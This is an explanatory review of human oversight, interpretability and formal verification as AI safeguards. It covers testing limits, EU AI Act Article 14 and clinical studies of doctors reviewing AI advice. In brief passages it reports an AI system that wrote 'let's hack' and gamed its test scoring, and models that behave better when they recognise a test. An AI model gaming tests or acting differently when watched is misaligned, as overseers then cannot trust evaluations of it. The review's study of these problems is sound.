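# Human oversight, interpretability and formal verification as safeguards for AI

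## What each of the three safeguards is meant to establish

Human oversight means that a person monitors an AI system and can intervene to keep its risks acceptably low. Interpretability is research that explains a system's behaviour from its internal workings. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement. The three safeguards support different kinds of claim, and a system that looks safe by one may be unsafe by another.

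### The systems in question

Most of today's general-purpose AI consists of neural networks. A neural network is made of simple computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it came through, called a weight, then combines the results and passes on a new number. During training, an algorithm runs the network on a very large set of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The numbers the neurons compute while processing an input are called activations, and they differ from one input to the next.

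No programmer writes the rules that a neural network learns in training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network might learn to detect edges, and deeper layers might learn to pick out faces or objects. An engineer who wants to know why an ordinary program rejected a form can look for the line of code responsible, but a large neural network has billions of weights and no such line.

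A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and taking actions. Today it is often a language model with software around it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

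### Three kinds of claim

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a hospital tool that estimates the probability of bleeding in each head CT scan. The same tool can illustrate how the three safeguards differ.

A radiologist exercises oversight by reading the tool's output for a particular patient and overriding it when it is wrong. This gives the hospital a chance to stop a fault as it happens. The radiologist can do this without understanding the network, but the tool goes on making the same mistakes.

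An interpretability researcher would study the network's activations as it processes scans to find out what drives the score. It might be the blood, or it might be a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on urgent cases, in which case good results at that hospital would mean little elsewhere. The researcher's claim is about the cause of the network's behaviour, and the evidence for it can be strong or weak. An explanation that fits thousands of scans may still leave out something that matters on the next one.

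Formal verification is meant to prove that, for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) has a property P. The set and the property together make up the specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For instance, one could try to prove that changing the brightness of a given scan's pixels by less than 1% never changes the tool's verdict. The proof would cover every such altered scan, far more than anyone could test. It would still hold if the tool had misdiagnosed the original scan, because the specification doesn't include the correct diagnosis.

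Engineers use a separate word, validation, for checking that a specification captures what people need. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes validation from verification and illustrates the difference with an AI system that found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. The system would have met a specification that required only passing the tests.

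Even with a good specification, a mathematical proof may not establish how a real system will behave. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, named two weaknesses of proofs about software. The first is that a proof can contain an error, which they expected better techniques to make much rarer. The second, which they thought more fundamental, is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may not match the product in the real world.

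### What an overseer needs

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) describes oversight as monitoring and intervening, typically while the system runs, with the aim of sufficiently reducing risk. The report came out of a summer 2025 meeting at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre, where about thirty researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law worked on what makes oversight effective. Having a person oversee a system does not by itself make it safer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that determine whether oversight works.

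- Epistemic access, meaning the relevant knowledge. The overseer must know that a risk is imminent and which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Causal power, the ability to change the outcome. A broken stop button does not provide it. Nor does a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections as a matter of course.
- Self-control. The overseer must be able to decide on an action and carry it through. The example here is a person who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal mind wanders.
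- Fitting intentions. The overseer must want to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises a university admissions system could use the power to override it to do harm.

Intentions can also fail in less dramatic ways, as when an overseer's duties conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who may struggle both to guard against unfairness in hiring and to invite only the best candidates. They also observe that knowledge, power and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An overseer who lacks them is therefore a poor safeguard, and a poor choice of person to blame when something goes wrong. Organisations may still be tempted to rely on such an overseer for both purposes, and Gaube and colleagues call the result an illusion of control. The conditions also have some legal weight, because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight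 of high-risk systems.

The framework that Gaube and colleagues developed from the seminar turns the conditions into steps. To monitor successfully, overseers must have the right information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, the skill and the willingness to act, and the situation must offer an action that works. A weakness at any step limits how effective the oversight can be. If an overseer notices 80% of the faults, acts on 90% of those and succeeds in 90% of the attempts, more than a third of the faults still get through.

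Some faults don't show in any single case. A tool that is slightly less accurate for one group of patients can look fine on every scan a radiologist reviews. The framework therefore adds two slower layers to real-time oversight. Developers watch aggregate results and retrain the system, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. According to the framework, real-time oversight may not be feasible at all for systems of many interacting agents, and developers might have to build in limits before release.

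The most awkward difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely with reliable systems, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. So the share of real faults that an overseer catches may well fall as faults become rarer, and testing also tends to miss rare faults.

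### Why testing cannot settle the matter

None of this would matter so much if developers could test a system until they were sure of it. They more or less can for common faults, but the amount of testing needed rises quickly as faults become rarer, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose a system fails on any one trial with probability p, and n independent trials produce no failure. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, so we solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Cook (2010) derives it in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged it on surgeons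 who were reporting no deaths in their series of operations. After 100 operations without a death, the true risk could still be as high as 3%.

A claim of less than one failure in a million therefore needs about three million clean trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this kind of reasoning to the prompt collections researchers use to test language models for harmful answers. The well-known AdvBench has 520 prompts, so by the rule of three a perfect score is still consistent with a harm rate of nearly 0.6%. Kaur partly defends such tests. For a harm that occurs in 1% of cases, 299 clean answers are enough to keep the risk of wrongly certifying the model below 5%. But 520 clean answers are very weak evidence on whether the harm rate is one in a thousand or half that, because they multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77.

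A model that fails once in a million requests will fail about a thousand times in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce the unwanted behaviour, and observed that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. From that trend they could forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. This is useful, but it is still an extrapolation, and it requires future queries to resemble the tested ones.

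The rule of three also requires the clean trials to come from the conditions of actual use, which is hard to arrange with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models increasingly distinguish tests from deployment. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean record shows only how it behaves when tested, and three million more trials of the same kind would not show how it behaves in use.

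Agents add a further complication because they can try again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages. An evaluator starts the agent ten times at each stage, and it fails all forty times. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, the developer can claim with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task within 169 attempts at single stages. If the agent keeps its progress, the claim holds for only 10 such attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than from the evaluator's prepared starting points, which the test does not check.

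Engineers have met the same limit in aviation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (NASA Langley Research Center, 1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which amounts to one failure in about 10 billion hours on average. Testing one copy would take an average of about 1.14 million years to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs as they are found does not make such testing practical. Extrapolating from the failure record of one experimental program, Butler and Finelli calculated that it would need 23 corrections to reach the target, and that the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

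The target was not absurd, because even at one critical failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out. They reached Butler and Finelli's conclusion with a different argument. On their analysis, an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for t₀ hours without failure should put the chance of a further t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). This chance is one half when t equals t₀, so even odds of another billion hours without failure require a billion such hours already on record. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure must in effect have believed the system was that reliable before the test began.

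Such a belief needs grounds, and more of the same testing cannot practically supply them. Cheaper computing has raised the limit on how much testing is practical, but a limit remains. Looking back after nearly two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that simulation had made much longer tests practical. The doubt then shifts to the test equipment, including the software that decides whether each answer was correct. They also complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

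### Three questions for every case

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) concludes that a claim of dependability has to be explicit, because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions. A claim about a safeguard has to be explicit too, and three questions help to make it so.

Each safeguard can catch only some faults. The radiologist can catch a missed bleed on an individual scan, but probably not a slow loss of accuracy across thousands of patients. A proof that small changes in brightness don't alter the model's diagnosis rules out that kind of fault completely, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis is correct.

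The strength of the evidence a check provides depends on how often it catches real faults and how often it reports faults that are not there. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose a test provokes harmful behaviour with 90% probability if a model is unsafe and 10% if it is safe. One clean result is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. If the probability is 90% in both cases, a clean result provides no evidence. Much of the hope for interpretability rests on finding checks like the first, which distinguish unsafe models from safe ones.

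The result of each safeguard holds only under certain conditions. For oversight, the overseer must have the knowledge, power, self-control and intention to act, in routine use as well as during trials. An interpretability finding must also hold for inputs that the researchers never examined. A proof depends on its specification and on the match between the mathematical description and the system that people actually run.

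## Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a law that requires human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems face the Act's strictest rules, apart from outright bans. They include AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as decisions about jobs, credit, education and the administration of justice, and AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, which Annex I covers. Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. Article 26 adds duties for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

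### What the overseer must be able to do

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

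The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be in a position to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system only makes recommendations;
- interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
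- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Stopping the system is easy for a tool that ranks job applicants but much harder for a vehicle at speed, where cutting the power may be the most dangerous option.

The fifth paragraph covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly accepts one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in a hundred. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a close lookalike may well fool both reviewers. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a lot of harm.

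According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They may otherwise organise the work as they like.

Together, the two articles cover knowledge and the power to act, which are much of what an overseer needs to be effective. They do not mention the overseer's intentions.

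None of these duties applies yet. The first of the high-risk rules would have taken effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

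### What the text leaves open

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not set the share of errors an overseer must catch or a method for measuring it. An overseer who stops one in ten wrongful rejections by a hiring tool is plainly worse than one who stops nine in ten, but the wording does not settle whether either is effective enough. The qualifiers add to the uncertainty, since oversight must "aim" to reduce risk and providers must enable the overseer's abilities "as appropriate and proportionate".

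Article 14's vagueness is reasonable in one respect, because the article covers both exam marking and border cameras, and no single number would suit both. But providers still need to know when they have done enough to comply, and authorities need to be able to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies effective oversight as a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle.

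Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A person who is aware of this tendency can still accept a wrong answer, yet a provider might argue that a warning in the manual satisfies the requirement.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that the EDPS considers mistaken or misleading, and gives a case or an experiment for each.

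People assume that an AI system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand control to a person when something unusual comes up. The second assumption can be wrong because even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the case to a person.

Seven are about people and machines working together:

- automation does not influence human judgement;
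- a decision is not automated if a person supervises it;
- the overseer has the authority to disagree;
- a person and a machine together do better than either alone;
- the means of overriding the system work in practice;
- explanations of the output improve oversight;
- oversight can make up for a defective system.

The other three are that overseers know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that they want to.

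The formal rules in several of the cases would have looked acceptable. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers had the authority to override the result, as Article 14 would require, but lacked the support that Article 26 demands. They had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

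In other cases, oversight failed because the overseer was not paying attention. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, was watching a television programme on a phone. The EDPS connects this with the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its work. Bainbridge concluded that the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If she is right, overseers may lack the first ability the Act lists, monitoring a system well enough to detect anomalies, when the system outperforms them.

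The assumption about explanations matters for Article 14's clause on interpretation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepts that explanations can help, especially when they are simple and the task is hard, but they can also make people trust a wrong answer more. An explanation of how a system handles routine cases may not reveal that it handles the present case badly.

### An experiment on fair and unfair advice

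The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether overseers correct discriminatory AI recommendations (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025). According to the EDPS, 1,400 professionals took part in field experiments on human resources and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system and others decided without them. The researchers used two systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. They also held interviews and workshops.

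The researchers found that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, which suggests that human oversight was not a good filter for discrimination. Participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or left them implicit.

The lack of a difference may mean that participants could not tell which advice was unfair, since discrimination often shows only across many decisions. It may also mean that fairness was not their goal. The finding about company interests suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right, and it is the more troubling one for the law. Better training and clearer displays might help people who fail to notice unfairness, but they would do little for people who notice it and have other priorities. An overseer who is free to override recommendations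 can also reject fair ones.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, had the same weakness on a national scale. It compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but their performance targets rewarded the number issued, and many employees processed them without a proper review. According to the EDPS, the staff understood enough to override the system and in theory had the power to do so.

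### Whether the duty does more harm than good

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that rules like Article 14 can do damage. According to Crick's summary in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the policies often assume that people can do things which the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, and they may give false reassurance about flawed or controversial systems. An oversight rule can then legitimise a system that should not be in use, and leave the overseer with the blame when the system fails.

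The effect of requiring human oversight depends largely on what would happen without the rule. Suppose a benefits agency's algorithm makes 100 harmful errors a year and its reviewers stop 30 of them. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the rule prevents 30 errors. If the agency would have repaired or dropped the algorithm because it had no other way to defend it, the rule allows 70 errors. Green's argument is strongest in the second case, which is probably more common when a system is already controversial.

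UK data protection law gives organisations a further reason to add a reviewer. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that since 5 February 2026 people have had specific rights over significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. They can obtain information about the decision, make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the outcome. These safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the result. The lower the threshold for meaningful involvement, the more easily an organisation can remove these safeguards by adding a reviewer.

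*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that having a "human in the loop" is not enough to make human involvement meaningful, and calls for stronger data protection rules on automated decisions. According to Crick, a scientific adviser in the UK government writing in a personal capacity, the committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer must also have enough time, and permission to act on that view. The committee also recommended prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent regulator with power to punish wrongdoing.

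The EDPS accepts most of the critics' evidence but still wants to keep human oversight, because a person watching a system in operation can step in before a decision takes effect, whereas an audit usually comes afterwards. It regards oversight as one safeguard among several, a complement to a sound system and never an excuse for a defective one. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer to presume that the system is making the decisions. It also wants outside audits of both the overseers and the software. It recommends that investigators assigning blame ask why the system produced more alerts than a controller could handle before they ask why the controller missed one.

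This is a good answer to the charge of false reassurance if somebody collects the evidence, but a weaker answer to the Joint Research Centre's results. An audit can reveal that overseers are serving the company's interests, but the company must then want to change that. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, comes closer to addressing that problem by arguing that the quality of oversight depends largely on relationships among the people around a system, not only on how one person interacts with it.

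### What compliance can show

An inspector can press the stop button to see whether the system halts safely, read the training records, and check that the overseer's job description includes the authority to override the system. Even these checks would improve on some current practice. According to a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough.

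These checks don't establish that the overseer notices errors. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, describes Article 14 as a capability standard because it requires that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present. But a regulator can observe only procedure, such as who has the job and what training they received, which Bauer considers a poor proxy for capability. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the distinction between capability and procedure is sound. For example, the Polish advisers had formal authority to override, which would have passed an inspection of the paperwork.

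Records of how often people agree with a system are also weak evidence of how well they oversee it. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have been rubber-stamping, but a perfect overseer would also agree 95% of the time with a system that is right 95% of the time. An overseer who rejected one recommendation in twenty at random would have the same agreement rate but catch only 5% of the errors.

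Telling these two overseers apart requires knowing which cases contain errors. The EDPS recommends a method from airport security as a model. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into screeners' X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, and the screeners then learn which ones they found and which they missed. Planting faults also makes it possible to measure a reviewer's catch rate much sooner. If one case in 10,000 contains a real fault, a reviewer who handles 200 cases a day will take about ten working years to see 50 real faults. With two planted faults a day, the reviewer sees 50 in five weeks. If the reviewer finds 45 of them, the catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%.

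The figure may hold only while the planting continues, because reviewers who meet two faults a day are likely to be more alert than reviewers who meet one every ten weeks. It also covers only faults that somebody thought to plant. Neither Article 14 nor the staffing duty in Article 26 explicitly requires a test with planted faults, but a provider could write one into the instructions for use, and the deployer would then have to carry it out.

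## Doctors checking a diagnostic AI

A doctor who reviews an AI system's diagnoses can correct wrong answers but also overturn right ones. When the AI is accurate, the harm from overturning right answers can easily outweigh the benefit of correcting wrong ones. Most laboratory experiments on this kind of review have had discouraging results, but a very large trial in breast cancer screening went well.

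### When review reduces errors

Suppose the diagnosis is a simple yes or no, so that rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one. A reviewer then lowers the error rate only if

AI error rate × catch rate > AI success rate × overturn rate

where the overturn rate is the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer wrongly rejects.

If a diagnostic AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and a doctor reviewing its answers corrects 30% of its errors but overturns 3% of its correct answers, the review raises the error rate from 5% to 6.35%. In 10,000 cases, the AI makes 500 errors and the doctor corrects 150 of them. The doctor also overturns 285 of the 9,500 correct answers, which leaves 635 errors in total.

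This reviewer is ten times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so the reviewer rejects more right answers than wrong ones. The table shows the results when the same reviewer works with better and worse systems, and how low the overturn rate must be for a 30% catch rate to do any good.

| AI error rate | Error rate after review | Overturn rate must be below |
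|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.4% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 6.35% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 3.67% | 0.3% |

As a diagnostic AI becomes more accurate, the doctor reviewing it has fewer errors to catch and is more likely to overrule a correct answer when they disagree. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. If the doctors followed their own opinion in every disagreement, accuracy would fall to 80%. To improve on the AI, they would have to recognise the cases in which they are more likely than the AI to be right.

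The condition counts all errors equally, but a missed brain bleed is far worse than an unnecessary second scan. The reviewer in the example introduces 1.9 errors for each one corrected, which could still be worthwhile if the corrected errors are on average more than 1.9 times as harmful as the ones introduced.

### Physicians with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested what happens when an AI deteriorates while doctors are using it (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026). They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds each as normal or abnormal. The participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its advice by hand to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten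 and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that the system was malfunctioning.

In the first block, the physicians classified 81% of the recordings correctly. The AI alone scored 90%, so review nearly doubled the errors. Because the AI made only one mistake in that block, the physicians must have rejected at least 9% of its correct answers.

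In the other three blocks, the physicians did better than the AI but worse than physicians working without it. All of the AI's answers in the last block were wrong, so the physicians' score there is also the share of errors they caught, which was 58%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. After the experiment, only 12.5% of the participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, rising to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly about changes.

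Half the participants had to give their own verdict before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to protect people from bad advice. But in the last block, this group scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the advice first. The group's initial verdicts had not become less accurate over the session, so its members often had the right answer and gave it up. Their confidence in those verdicts still fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants wrongly doubted themselves instead of the AI.

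The experiment was small, with 24 people in each group, and the blocks always came in the same order. It also can't separate the effect of the wrong advice in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. The participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. A real malfunction would probably be less drastic and so harder to notice, though a doctor with more information might be better able to correct individual errors.

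In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians feedback after every decision, which the heart-sound participants did not get. They ran two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, and the physicians could have discovered this from the recovery figures.

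In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving averages of 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct answer was 50 for both groups.

In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the rest, when both ratings should have been zero.

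Doctors who follow an AI's advice can fail to collect the evidence that would show the advice is wrong, which may help explain why the physicians didn't see through the labels. Someone who treats 27 of 30 patients has only three untreated patients for comparison, too few to judge whether a drug works. In the first experiment, the physicians left many more of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, and their rating for that group was almost exactly right.

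The AI accounts for only part of the second result, because people tend to credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The experiment had no group that worked without labels, so only the difference between the two ratings is clearly an effect of the AI. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to clinics, because the physicians identified themselves as such on an online survey platform and knew nothing about their patients beyond the label.

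Experience seems to help doctors catch a diagnostic AI's mistakes, but not enough to make their checks reliable. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

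Training doctors in AI does not reliably protect them from its errors either. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI worked through six diagnostic cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Those given suggestions with errors planted in three of the cases scored 73.3%, while those given error-free suggestions scored 84.9%.

### Ignoring good advice

Doctors also reject correct advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. Without the AI's help, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI gave all of those cases a high probability of severe narrowing, but the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly with its help.

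*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people reject correct AI advice and how often they accept wrong advice, using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. Four of the datasets were medical, and others covered tasks such as spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer and was right, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, the person kept the correct answer 80% of the time. People tended to keep their first answers, which protected them from bad advice but also led them to reject a lot of good advice.

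Berger and colleagues compared giving people AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge the case separately, so no one has to evaluate advice. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure by combining judgements that people had made without AI. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

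The gain came from cases where the AI disagreed with the first person. On average, this happened in 34 of 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of them and wrong in 13. People with advice settled about 18 of the 34 correctly. The tiebreakers settled about 21 correctly, agreeing with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and rejecting its answer in 47% of those where it was wrong.

Following the AI in every disagreement would also have settled 21 correctly. On these averages, the second person adds hardly anything to the AI's accuracy, although the procedure ensures that a human has approved every answer. The procedure needs a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and it needs people who are good at the task. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on detecting fake hotel reviews, a task that unaided people got right 51% of the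 time.

Asking doctors to judge first has had better results with language models than with heart sounds. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the clinician's. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the AI, and 85% when the AI gave its analysis first. The trial was too small to distinguish the last two scores. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI.

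Clinicians who went first typed their diagnoses into the system, where the AI could see them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. Everett and colleagues think the AI was anchoring on what the clinician had written. If so, its agreement in those cases was worth much less than an independent opinion. To get an independent opinion, a hospital would have to keep the doctor's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the doctor.

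Better information about the AI might make doctors more selective about when to follow its advice. In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five ways. Stating the system's overall accuracy, the usual practice, did not improve decisions. Telling people how the AI had done on similar earlier cases did help, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. The participants did not report understanding the system any better.

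This result fits the condition for useful review. A reviewer cannot tell from an AI's overall error rate which cases are worth challenging, because an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases overall may be wrong in 30% of cases like the one on the screen. For review to be useful at a 5% error rate, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, while at 30% a little over twice as likely is enough.

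### The Swedish breast screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial is the best evidence that doctors and AI can work well together in routine care. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the system also marked suspicious areas on the image.

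Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. Radiologists called back 1,110 women for further tests in the AI group and 1,027 in the standard group. The number called back who did not have cancer was almost the same, at 772 and 765. The AI group required 44% fewer readings than the standard group, 61,248 compared with 109,692.

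A screening programme can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Radiologists overlooked some of these cancers, and others grew later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 and 93. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women who were given the all-clear, was 98.5% in both groups.

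The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening did not produce over 20% more interval cancers than standard screening. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result narrowly met that standard. The trial clearly showed that AI reduced work, but it did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although some readers might take the university's headline about "fewer missed cancer cases" to mean that it did.

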